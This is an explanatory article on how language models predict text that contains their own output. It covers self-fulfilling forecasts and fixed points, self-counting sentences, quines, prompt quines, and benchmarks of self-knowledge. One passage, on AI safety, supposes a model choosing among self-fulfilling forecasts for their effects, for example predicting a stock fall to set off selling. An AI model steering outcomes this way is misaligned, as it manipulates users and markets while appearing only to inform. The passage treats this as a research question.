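# Self-consistent prediction: language models forecasting text that contains their own output

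## Forecasting a text that includes the forecast

A self-consistent prediction is a prediction about a text or an event that agrees with what happens when the prediction is itself part of it. Economists and philosophers have long argued about the public version of the problem, in which a published forecast moves the people who read it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a smaller and cleaner version, because anyone can ask a model to forecast a text that the model is about to write. A prompt of this sort might run:

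> Write a story of about 200 words whose last word is a colour. Before the story, on a line of its own, state which colour word it will end with.

Suppose the model writes "blue" on the first line, and the story ends with a boat heading out into the blue. The prediction is correct, but a reader can't tell why from the text alone. The story might have ended with "blue" even without the prediction. The model might have chosen "blue" arbitrarily and then fitted the ending to it. Or several colours might have worked equally well, and something made the model prefer blue.

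### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives each word a probability of coming next: 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". A selection rule picks one word, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. If the rule picks "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 77%.

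The selection rule strongly affects forecasting. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, so the same model with the same prompt always writes the same text. Sampling, the usual method, draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs soon diverge. The temperature setting adjusts how random the draw is. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 95%, which is close to greedy decoding.

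When the model writes its first line under sampling, many endings are still possible, and later random draws will settle which one appears. By the time it reaches the ending, the first line is part of its input. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, offers little practice at predicting text that includes the model's own output. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training procedure ignores the model's own guess at each step and supplies the correct next word instead. The model therefore learns to continue documents whose first lines someone else wrote.

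### Fixed points

Suppose the first line now states a probability: "with probability *p*, this story ends in blue". Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that the story ends in blue when it opens with that line. The forecast is right when *f*(*p*) = *p*. An experimenter can estimate *f* without any theory of the model by typing the line herself with *p* at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and counting the blue endings over many runs at each value.

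In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a rule returns unchanged. A forecast of text that includes the forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct once made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) applies the same notion to experts in general, calling a prediction a fixed point if it equals what the expert believes given that they have made it.

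A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose a café's customers dislike crowds, so more of them stay at home when the morning forecast gives a higher probability *p* of a full house, and the actual probability becomes *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The only fixed point is *p* = 0.5. If the forecaster may only announce "yes" (*p* = 1) or "no" (*p* = 0), even a more skilled forecaster can't give a correct answer, because "yes" empties the café and "no" fills it.

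In other cases the forecast feeds itself. Three committee members vote on a project, and each independently votes in favour with a probability equal to the announced chance that the project will pass. It passes if at least two of them agree, which has probability

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Setting this equal to *p* and factoring gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so there are three fixed points: 0, 0.5 and 1. All three are accurate forecasts, but 0.5 is unstable. If the announced forecast is 0.6, the true chance becomes 0.648. Correcting the forecast to 0.648 raises the true chance to about 0.72, and repeated corrections converge to 1. Starting from 0.4, they converge to 0.

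If *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced probability never makes the actual probability jump, then it has at least one fixed point. On a graph of the actual probability against the announced one, fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at 0, because no probability is less than 0, and ends on or below it at 1, because none is greater than 1. Since the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

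This argument depends on *f* being continuous. If every café customer comes when the announced probability is under a half and stays away otherwise, *f* drops from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, so no forecast is correct.

Brouwer's theorem, a result in topology, extends the same reasoning to a forecast over many outcomes at once, such as a probability for each colour. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used it in 1954 to show that correct public predictions exist, against earlier claims that they were impossible. Heitzig's main concern is that there are often too many of them. His example is a founder who asks an AI system for her startup's chance of success, knowing that investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, though 0.8 is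 unstable. Neither the founder's question nor accuracy in the sense of *f*(*p*) = *p* gives a reason to report one of these rather than another, though a scoring rule, a formula that grades forecasts against outcomes, may well favour one.

### Foreseeing, complying and choosing

Foreseeing means that, when the model writes the first line, its internal state already carries information about the ending it would have written anyway. There is decent evidence that models can plan a word before they reach it, at least over short distances. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways of finishing a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model can improvise word by word and look for a rhyme near the end of the line, or it can choose "rabbit" early and build the line towards it. An earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested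 that the model plans ahead. Without intervention, it ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features (patterns of internal activity) associated with "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

Two later studies suggest that this was no quirk of one model:

- In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the experimenters intervened at the end of a couplet's first line. They multiplied the activity of its rhyme features by −3 and that of another couplet's rhyme features by 7. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then switched to the new rhyme.
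- *What's the plan?* (2026) looked at the article that a model writes in front of an answer noun, where the right choice depends on a noun that has yet to appear. It found evidence of planning in all 23 of its models.

Still, a line of verse is much shorter than a 200-word story, and preparing a word is different from naming it in advance. When the ending depends on future random draws, even a perfect forecaster can only give probabilities.

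The model can comply without foresight, because it puts some colour on the first line and that line then shapes the ending. One reason is that chatbots are trained to follow instructions, and the prompt more or less asks for a match. But a model without such training might comply too. When a person writes a document, an opening line that announces the ending is strong evidence about the ending, because the author usually knew it. A model that extends this pattern to a first line it wrote itself will write a matching ending, even if it has no goal of being right.

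*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the general mechanism auto-suggestive delusion. For example, a trader might buy a stock only when he has private information that the price will rise. A model that learns from his actions, without access to the information, learns that profit follows buying. When the model does the trading, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise, so it predicts a profit whatever the market is doing.

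*Shaking the foundations* (2021) had already worked out the correct treatment, which is to count the model's own tokens as interventions. Suppose a model must infer a hidden fact θ, such as an author's intention, from three words, the second of which it wrote itself. It should compute P(θ | *x*₁, do(*x*₂), *x*₃), where "do" marks *x*₂ as the model's own word. The probability of *x*₂ then drops out of the calculation, and only the other two words count as evidence about θ. By this standard, a model's own "blue" on the first line gives it no evidence about anyone's plan. Treating the word as evidence does no damage in the colour prompt, because the model also writes the ending and so makes its mistaken inference come true. The same error can lose the trading model money, because its purchases do not decide the price.

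A model can choose between announcements only if more than one of them would come true. This is the normal situation for a compliant model. If it always follows its first line, every colour is a fixed point, and it still has to write one. It may write "blue" only because the word is common, which would tell us nothing about its aims, or because of what a blue ending would lead to, such as a story that is easier to finish or a reader who is better pleased. The text would be the same in either case. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter would have to change what follows from each colour, keep all the colours equally self-fulfilling, and see whether the model's choice changes.

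Self-consistent prediction interests people who work on AI safety mainly because a system might select one fixed point over the others for its effects. That would be a sign of goal-directed behaviour, in a system whose users may think they are only getting information. Consistency alone is compatible with passive prediction, since a system can reach it by foresight or by compliance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that training on historical text doesn't determine whether a model will take its own influence into account. The model's predictions never influenced that text, so training gives it no incentive to consider its influence. Training gives it no incentive to ignore that influence either, because the text contains no case where a prediction should have had an effect and didn't. The paper gives the example of a model that forecasts stock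 prices for people who trade on its answers. The model could predict a decline, set off a wave of selling and turn out to be right. The example is hypothetical, and whether any model selects forecasts in this way is an empirical question.

### One context or two

The colour prompt is a same-context design, meaning the model can see its prediction while it writes the predicted text and can therefore comply with it. A separate-context design splits the task into two runs, neither of which includes the other's text. In one, the experimenter describes the story task and asks only for the word the model would end the story with. In the other, the model gets the story task with no mention of a prediction, so a match can't come from complying with one.

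*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) uses a task of this kind. A model must predict the *k*-th word of the response it would give to a prompt, with *k* between 1 and 10. It may not reason in writing first, so it cannot simply draft the response and count. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. A correct prediction need not reflect privileged access, which is information about a model that the model itself can use but an outside predictor with the same evidence cannot. For example, anyone who has noticed that a model often starts responses with "The" can predict some of its first words.

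A score of 60% is also hard to judge without a noise ceiling, the best score that a perfect predictor could reach given the randomness in the behaviour or its measurement. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), who compute ceilings for their own tests of self-knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that without one, a low score could mean that the predictions are worthless or that there was nothing measurable to predict.

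Suppose a model is given the plain story task many times and ends with blue in 40% of runs, red in 30%, green in 20% and yellow in 10%. A perfect forecaster who has to name one colour will name blue and be right 40% of the time. If the model instead answers the prediction question by drawing a colour independently from the same distribution, its prediction will match the story's colour with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. An experimenter who expected a score near 100% would dismiss this as failure, even though the model represents its own tendencies perfectly.

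The ceiling depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, if the ending depends on that one draw, the share of blue rises to about 53%, and the ceiling rises with it. Under greedy decoding, the ceiling is 100%. Asking for a probability instead of a colour avoids the loss from having to name a single word, but the measurement then adds noise. Over 100 runs, an outcome with a true rate of 40% will typically occur 35 to 45 times, so even the exact answer will look a few points off.

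These numbers also help interpret a same-context result. Suppose the model names its colour on the first line and the ending matches in 95% of runs, while the ceiling for the same story without that line is 40%. The first line must have changed the ending, because predicting the ending the model would have written anyway could not produce a score above 40%.

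## Sentences that must state facts about themselves

The simplest case of self-prediction is a reply that must state its own length. Suppose a model answers only with "The total number of words in this response is N". Nine words come before the number, and any one-word number brings the total to ten, so the sentence is true only if N is ten. A model will get this right if it counts its words and includes the number itself.

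Counting letters is harder because the names of numbers differ in length. In "This sentence contains N letters", the other four words have 4 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 27 letters, so N must equal 27 plus the number of letters in its own name. The names of numbers below a hundred have between 3 and 12 letters, so the total must be from 30 to 39, which leaves ten candidates to check. The last column of the table replaces "contains" with "comprises", which is one letter longer.

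| Number written in the sentence | Letters in its name | True total with "contains" | True total with "comprises" |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirty | 6 | 33 | 34 |
| thirty-one | 9 | 36 | 37 |
| thirty-two | 9 | 36 | 37 |
| thirty-three | 11 | 38 | 39 |
| thirty-four | 10 | 37 | 38 |
| thirty-five | 10 | 37 | 38 |
| thirty-six | 9 | **36** | 37 |
| thirty-seven | 11 | 38 | 39 |
| thirty-eight | 11 | **38** | 39 |
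| thirty-nine | 10 | 37 | 38 |

The sentence "This sentence contains thirty-six letters" is true, and it remains true if "thirty-six" is changed to "thirty-eight". If "contains" is replaced with "comprises", no number makes the sentence true. The continuity argument that guarantees a fixed point for probabilities does not apply here, because the letter count changes in whole steps and can skip the value that would match the stated number.

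### Correcting the number until it fits

One way to make "This sentence contains ... letters" true is to fill in any number in words, count the letters, replace the number with the count, and repeat until the two match. Starting from thirty, the sentence has 33 letters. With thirty-three it has 38, and thirty-eight is correct. Starting from thirty-one, the process goes straight to thirty-six, which is also correct. Of the starting numbers from one to ninety-nine, 31 lead to thirty-six and 68 to thirty-eight. The starting guess decides which true sentence results, even if whoever made the guess had no preference between them. If "comprises" replaces "contains", the process never stops and ends up alternating between thirty-eight and thirty-nine.

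The procedure is much older than language models. In *Self-documenting Sentences*, Bogomolny credits the logician Raphael Robinson with a puzzle sentence that has ten blanks, one for the number of times each digit from 0 to 9 appears in it. If every blank starts as 1, the sentence contains eleven 1s, ten in the blanks and one where the sentence names the digit 1. Entering 11 in the blank for 1 raises the count to twelve. Changing that entry to 12 lowers the count to eleven again, but adds a second 2. The sentence is true with 11 in the blank for 1, 2 in the blank for 2, and 1 in every other blank.

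The iteration does not always reach a solution. As Bogomolny points out, it can settle into a cycle, and some solutions are "repelling", meaning that corrections lead away from them, as they did from the unstable forecast of 0.5 in the committee vote.

*In Quest of a Pangram* (Sallows, 1992) describes the difficulty of writing a sentence that counts all its own letters. Suppose every total is right except that the sentence claims five x's and has six. Changing "five" to "six" adds an x, making seven. Changing "six" to "seven" then removes that x, leaving six. No correction to the x count alone can work, so the writer has to reword something else, which changes other totals.

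In 1983 the Dutch journalist Rudy Kousbroek published a self-counting sentence in Dutch and dared Sallows to produce an English version beginning "This pangram contains" (a pangram uses every letter of the alphabet). Sallows had already written programs that repeatedly corrected the totals, but the programs always got stuck in loops. He switched to testing combinations of numbers blindly. Sixteen of the totals were uncertain, and with ten candidates for each, a mainframe testing ten sentences a second would have needed 31.7 million years. So he built a machine that tested a million a second, narrowed the ranges and let it run for 32 days, without success. He changed the verb several times before "This pangram lists" worked. Later "contains" also worked, once he had replaced the final "and" with "&".

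He estimates that about one opening in eight has a solution, and that about one in eight of those has two. His pairs of sentences with the same opening but different true totals are larger versions of the thirty-six and thirty-eight example.

### Number first or number last

A model that replies without any preliminary working can't go back and change a number after counting, as Sallows could. When it reaches the number in "This sentence contains N letters", its input already contains 20 letters. It has to look ahead one word, to the seven letters in "letters", and allow for the length of the number it is about to write.

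After writing "This sentence contains forty", a model can still make the sentence true by choosing the remaining words to fit the number. For example, "This sentence contains forty ordinary letters" has exactly 40 letters. Here the model made the number correct after writing it, unless it had already planned to use "ordinary" when it wrote "forty".

How much the model has to predict depends on where the number appears. At the end of a text, nearly everything the number describes is already there to count, and the model only has to allow for what the number itself adds. If the number comes at the start of a story, it describes words that do not exist yet. The model might know that its stories usually run to about 200 words, but this will rarely give the exact figure. To make "This story has 212 words" true, it would normally have to keep a running count and finish on word 212.

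Tests measure this second skill, fitting the text to a number, by having a user set the length. *Matches sentence count*, a small informal benchmark by NC Bench, asks for a set number of sentences. The models it lists, several from 2026 and some older, average 87.8%, and many score 100%. Words are harder to keep track of. According to *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), GPT-5-mini often misses the requested length when asked for 100, 200 or 250 words. A model that can't write 200 words on request is also unlikely to do so after announcing that length itself.

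Even when the number comes last, the model can get it wrong, because it still has to count. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) tested models on questions about text they had generated. On total word counts, GPT-4 scored 3%, while GPT-3.5 and two Llama models scored zero. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that difficulty with prediction isn't the only possible cause of a wrong self-count.

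### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning models produce a working text before they reply, and the user often sees only the reply. If "this response" refers to the reply alone, the model can draft a sentence in the working text, count it, correct it and copy out the result. Even if the number comes first in the reply, the model already has a complete draft in its input, so it is mostly counting and copying rather than forecasting. For the letter sentence, the model could work through the ten candidates in the table.

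Artificial Analysis' *Basis Eval* displays seven replies, from unnamed models, to the prompt "How many words are there in your response to this prompt". The replies show that it matters where a model puts its working, because any working in the reply adds to the word count. Only "This response contains five words." gives the correct count for the whole reply. Another reply was just "Four.", where "One." would have been correct.

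The longest reply opens with the sentence discussed above, using "eight" as the number. The model then correctly counts ten words in that sentence, tries "seven" instead, gets ten again, and never tries "ten". After several other wordings, it arrives at "There are seven words in this response", which would be true if it stood alone. But by then the reply is several hundred words long, because the model wrote its search in the reply and every word added to the count. The answer would have been right if the model had done the same search in a hidden working text and put only the last sentence in the reply. Seven replies from unidentified models can't support any estimate of how often this happens.

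Even with hidden working, the model can miscount the draft, get stuck in a loop as Sallows' programs did, or fail to carry the result over into the reply. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes give a final answer that differs from the conclusion of their own reasoning. A one-line draft is easy to copy, but if the model adds or drops a single word when copying a 200-word story with its length on the first line, the count becomes false.

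Hidden reasoning also makes a correct number weaker evidence of foresight, because the model may have already written the text out in its reasoning instead of predicting it. Experimenters sometimes can't check which happened. *A Case Study of Web App Coding with OpenAI Reasoning Models* notes that OpenAI's API did not show the reasoning of its o1 models. A test of foresight therefore has to turn the reasoning off or keep it too short to hold a draft.

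### *I am a Strange Dataset*

The main systematic test of such sentences is *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which came out early that year, before reasoning models. It contains 200 test examples written by experts. Each has one beginning and two endings with the same number of words. One ending makes the complete statement true, and the other would be true only if the statement described its beginning alone. For instance, "The number of words in this sentence is" can end with "nine" or "eight". The beginning has eight words, so a model that leaves the ending out of its count will prefer "eight", which is wrong. The dataset also has statements about spelling, grammar, word order and computer code.

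In the generation task, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a statement and checked which of two endings it considered more probable. The model did not have to write anything. In the verification task, it judged whether a complete statement was true. Answering "true" every time would score 50%, because half the statements are false. The researchers also scored verification by comparison, checking whether the model favoured "true" more strongly for the true statement than for its false partner. This is fairer when a statement is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge some are.

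The study tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Starling families, along with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For the human baseline, up to ten screened crowdworkers judged each statement. The table gives percentages, and its verification scores come from prompts that included a few worked examples.

| Task | Chance | Best open model | GPT-4 | Humans |
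|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 50 | 57.0 | no score | no score |
| Verification | 50 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 89.3 |
| Verification by comparison | 50 | 59.5 | 66.0 | 93.0 |

The 57% for generation came from the largest Llama 2 model, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, so it may well be due to chance. GPT-4 has no generation score because OpenAI's interface did not provide enough of its probabilities. GPT-4 scored 66% when it reasoned in writing before judging a statement, but it was sometimes right for the wrong reason. One statement was that the digit "1" appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times". This is true because the digit appears twice, but GPT-4 called it true after counting one digit and one occurrence of the word "one".

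These scores alone don't show that self-reference was the obstacle, since a model that can't count words will fail on any sentence. The researchers therefore replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" in 95 of the examples and put the original statement underneath. This control requires the same counting or grammatical analysis, but the model analyzes a separate sentence.

Removing the self-reference made little difference for most models. On the generation task, no open model improved, and several did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. Some scores for written reasoning changed a lot, but the open models often failed to answer "true" or "false" at all. GPT-4, by contrast, did better without self-reference on every measure, although the gain clearly exceeded the noise on only one, verification without worked examples, where it was 12 points.

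The control shows that counting and other language analysis were hard enough to make these models fail even without self-reference. It doesn't show that self-reference adds no difficulty, because a model that guesses on both versions will score about the same on both. Any added difficulty can be measured only in a model that has mastered the control, and GPT-4 was just starting to do so. Thrush and colleagues similarly read GPT-4's results as a hint that self-reference could remain a problem once the other skills improve.

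The design also limits what the test can show about forecasting, because the ending comes last and the model never has to commit to a claim about a long text it has yet to write. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can take its own final words into account.

These scores are out of date, since the researchers tested the commercial models in January 2024 and systems have improved greatly since then. No published scores on the dataset from reasoning models of 2025 or 2026 have turned up. As late as February 2026, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still summarised the original finding, that models perform at or near chance, as the state of knowledge. Current reasoning models probably do better because they can draft and count before answering, but this is a guess.

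### Circularity without counting

*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether self-reference itself is the obstacle, using statements about truth instead of numbers. Suppose statement A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. The truth of each statement depends on another, so following the references never settles any of them, but checking all eight combinations of true and false shows that only one is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

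Four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters had to classify systems of this kind and could reason briefly in writing. In the main comparison, every system had exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. The models still answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often than on matched systems where a constant replaced each reference that closed a loop. General difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the models called the problem inconsistent far less often when Bae restated the same conditions as plain logical constraints, even though accuracy fell from 32% to 18%.

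A smaller set of everyday sentences separated self-reference from circularity. Among self-referential sentences with the same solution, those whose truth can be settled step by step were judged "inconsistent" 23 points less often than those whose truth can't. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from circularity than from self-reference.

The two counting sentences differ in a similar way. In "The total number of words in this response is N", N must be ten, because any one-word number makes the sentence ten words long. In the letter sentence, the total includes the letters in the number's own name, so changing the number can change the total. If the same habit carries over to counting, a model might call the letter sentence impossible although it has two solutions. Bae did not test counting, but the experiment would be easy to run. It should mix solvable sentences like the "contains"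 version with impossible ones like the "comprises" version, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

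## Quines in code, in prompts and in self-descriptions

A quine is a program or text that outputs an exact copy of itself without reading its own text as input. It has to reproduce all of itself, whereas a self-counting sentence states only one fact about itself. It is named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who studied indirect self-reference.

### A program that prints itself

The obvious approach fails. The program `print('hello')` prints only the word hello. To print the whole program, a programmer could quote it inside a second `print`, but the new program is then longer than the text it prints, and quoting that one only adds another layer. The way out is to quote the program with a gap in it, and then fill the gap with the quotation itself. In Python this takes two lines:

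```python
s = 's = {!r}\nprint(s.format(s))'
print(s.format(s))
```

The first line is the data part. It stores a template under the name `s`, in which `\n` stands for a line break and `{!r}` marks a gap that Python will fill with a quoted text. The second line is the instruction part, which fills the gap in the template with the template and prints the result. The output appears in this order:

1. The template begins with `s = `, so Python prints that first.
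2. At the gap, Python inserts the whole template in quotation marks. This completes the first line of the program.
3. The template goes on with a line break and `print(s.format(s))`, which is the second line.

Python uses the data twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy into the pattern. The inserted copy contains a gap too, but Python leaves that one alone, so the process stops there. The same trick works in English for a reader who takes instructions literally:

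> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, explains why such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language. It guarantees that for any mechanical procedure *f* that takes a program's text and always returns a program's text, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), even if their texts differ. If *f* turns any text into a program that prints that text, then *f*(*e*) prints the text of *e*, so *e* also prints its own text and is a quine.

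The proof uses data twice in the same way. For any program text *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the program "run *x* on its own text, then run the program it outputs". Let *v* be a program that turns *x* into *f*(*d*(*x*)), and let *e* be *d*(*v*). Running *e* means running *v* on its own text, which outputs *f*(*d*(*v*)), and then running that output. Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, the output is *f*(*e*), so *e* does whatever *f*(*e*) does.

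In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) connect the theorem to a self-copying machine that John von Neumann designed in the 1940s. The machine uses its blueprint, which is the data part, twice. One component builds whatever the blueprint describes, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it. The theorem proves that programs with access to their own description are possible. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that any existing language model works this way.

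### GPT-4 writes a quine

Critch (2023), in *GPT can write Quines now (GPT-4)*, asked GPT-4 for a Python script that would print "Hello world" when run normally and its own source code when run with the option "-s". The script could not read or write files. GPT-4 produced a working script on the first try, using a template with a gap like the one above. Critch reported that the earlier GPT-3.5 had failed.

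Readers asked whether GPT-4 had copied the script from the internet. Several searched and found many Python quines, but none with the "Hello world" option. One noted that Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to programming tasks, describes the underlying pattern, so GPT-4 may have adapted a known trick to a new request. Another got GPT-3.5 to succeed too, after pointing out that its first script read its own file. Some of the scripts this reader accepted used Python's `inspect.getsource`, which also reads the source code from the file, so they broke the same rule.

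Nobody settled the question, and later models write far harder code, so the episode is mainly of historical interest. Even an entirely original quine would have shown nothing about self-prediction, because Python turns the script into output. To write the script, the model needs to know how Python behaves but doesn't need to know anything about its own behavior.

### Prompts that return themselves

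When a language model takes the place of the Python interpreter, whether a text is a quine depends on the model's behaviour. Let *M*(*x*) be the text that the model writes given the input *x*. A prompt quine is a prompt *x* for which *M*(*x*) = *x*, which makes it a fixed point of the model's input-output map. Under sampling, the output can vary between runs, so the useful measure is how often the model returns the prompt unchanged.

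Such prompts are easy to write. In the discussion of Critch's report, GPT-4 itself suggested "Kindly replicate this exact text: Kindly replicate this exact text." A reader tried this 30 times on GPT-3.5 and got an exact copy 29 times. The one failure lacked the final full stop. (A strictly literal reader would return only what follows the colon, so the prompt works because the model takes "this exact text" to mean the whole message.)

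The solution is trivial because the model can copy any text in its input, so the prompt only needs to include an instruction to repeat it. For the same reason, programmers don't count a program as a quine if it opens its own file and prints the contents. But that rule can't carry over directly to prompts, because a model always reads its prompt. A non-trivial version needs some other restriction. It could forbid any request to repeat the whole prompt, so that the model has to assemble the text from parts. It could require the model to repeat the prompt without being asked. Or it could require the text to reproduce something other than its own words, such as the behaviour of the model that wrote it.

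A personal blog post, *Quines in LLM* (2024), tries the first restriction. It calls echo prompts "cheating quines" and offers a prompt built like a program, with a paragraph named P and three instructions to return the first two lines of P, then P itself in a code block, then the last three lines of P. A model that follows the instructions exactly will return the entire prompt. The post reports that models often added or changed something. The prompt tests careful copying and instruction-following rather than forecasting.

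A text can also be a fixed point without describing or requesting anything. Liu's *Defying Transformers* (2025) searched for single tokens that a model repeats forever. It gave the model each token in the vocabulary on its own and checked whether the same token was the most likely to come next. In the models tested, which encode position the way most modern models do, a token that passes this check remains the most likely next token however many copies precede it.

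Every model had some of these tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had 802 before it was trained to follow instructions and 20 afterwards. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had 217,240 before instruction training, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. Many are tokens that people repeat, such as "blah", which appears ten times in a row in 66,000 places in one model's training data. These results assume greedy decoding. Some of the tokens had a probability close to zero and were chosen only because every other token was even less likely, so under sampling the repetition would soon stop.

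### Prompts that settle into repetition

Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, looked for repetition that nobody had asked for. In their "monologue" experiment, a model received a text, and each reply became its next input. The random seed changed at every step, so repetition wasn't just the result of reusing the same random draws. The researchers counted a run as self-replicating if the same text came back at least four times at regular intervals, so cycles counted as well as immediate repetition.

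They used three small open models, with 15 runs each. Qwen 1.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached this point after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, after 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took about 191. The smaller models usually ended up exchanging offers of help. TinyDolphin, for example, began with a random string of characters, apologised for not understanding it, and within a few steps was thanking itself for its willingness to help. Mistral's replies often repeated the meaning of the previous one in different words, such as "vital" for "essential".

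In the "soup" experiment, a randomly chosen model rewrote one text from a small population at each step, with one or more of the others as context. With TinyDolphin and Qwen, the texts converged until they differed by about two characters, but they never stayed identical for long. TinyDolphin put a space in front of everything it wrote, and Qwen removed a space at the end and added a line break, so each model altered the other's exact copy. When Mistral joined, a population that had started in several languages soon became English only, because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. One run started with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights and finished with comments on faulty web-page code.

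The process resembles correcting the number in a self-counting sentence until it fits, because in both cases feeding the result back in leads to a fixed point or a cycle that nobody chose in advance. Stenzel and colleagues compare the surviving texts to memes, which spread because they contain a request to be repeated. Their examples give little support to this, since an offer of help contains no such request. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot trained to be helpful answers one offer of help with another. The study is also small, and the researchers describe its examples as cherry-picked. Its three models come from different families, so it can't show that Mistral's size caused its delay.

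### The Quine Test

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tests whether a text can reproduce its author's behaviour instead of its own words. One model (the author) writes a description of itself, and another model (the receiver) gets that description as its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. If the description captures how the author makes decisions, the receiver should start making the same decisions. The description is like a quine's source code, and the receiver is like the computer that runs it.

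Ten models from nine developers took part, including DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5-Air, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each wrote descriptions of itself of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words, covering its values, preferences and how it makes decisions. The model knew in only some cases that another system would run its description to imitate it. The models exchanged descriptions within small groups, giving 20 author-receiver pairs.

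The behaviour to reproduce was a set of 110 choices between two short options. One item is a choice between a memorable rounded figure and the exact decimal figure for a headline. Another is whether a nation should put its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. Other items concern culture, ethics, AI governance and the model itself. Each model answered every item four times, twice with the options in each order. The order matters because some models choose mostly by position. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers excluded, changed its majority choice on 78% of items when the options swapped places.

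#### How the scores work

For each item, the researchers compared how often the author and the receiver chose the first option. Call these rates *p* and *q*. The score for the item is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

score = 1 − [*H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2]

Here *H* is the entropy in bits, which is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when it is an even split. Fidelity is the average score over all items. It is 1 if the two models choose at the same rates on every item, and 0 if they always choose opposite options.

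High fidelity scores are easy to reach, and they are not percentages of matching answers. If the author always picks the first option, an item scores 0.69 when the receiver picks that option half the time and 0.86 when the receiver picks it three times out of four. Unrelated models with no description to read average about 0.89, so the useful range is about 0.89 to 0.98.

Each score compares a set of choices with the choices the author makes under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The table gives the study's worked example, in which DeepSeek V3 is the author, GLM-4.5-Air is the receiver, and the description has about 500 words.

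| Score | Who answers | System prompt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, repeatability | new run of the author | generic | 0.985 |
| B, baseline | receiver | generic | 0.886 |
| F_cross | receiver | author's self-description | 0.831 |
| F_self | new run of the author | author's self-description | 0.929 |
| T_script, gain from the description | F_cross minus B | | −0.055 |

B measures how similar the two models were before either read anything. GLM's match with DeepSeek fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after GLM read DeepSeek's description (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.099 to −0.015), so the description made GLM less like DeepSeek.

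F_self is 0.098 higher than F_cross, but the gap between the two models was already 0.985 − 0.886 = 0.099 under the generic prompt. A new run of DeepSeek resembles DeepSeek before it reads anything, so the difference gives little reason to think that DeepSeek recognised something in its own description that GLM could not use. With the description, both models moved away from the author's usual choices by about the same amount.

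Repeatability averaged 0.979 across the ten models. It is below 1 because the models sample their answers. It serves as a noise ceiling here, although Babu and colleagues treat it as a benchmark rather than a strict limit.

#### Which texts transferred behaviour

The next table shows the average gain from different texts. "Native" descriptions are those a model writes about itself when it has not been assigned a character.

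| Text in the receiver's system prompt | Average gain in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Native self-description, 100 words | −0.014 |
| Native self-description, 500 words | −0.018 |
| Native self-description, 2,000 words | −0.013 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | −0.010 |
| List of the author's answers to the test items | +0.046 to +0.097 |
| Assigned policy | +0.198 |
| Self-description written under that policy | +0.185 |

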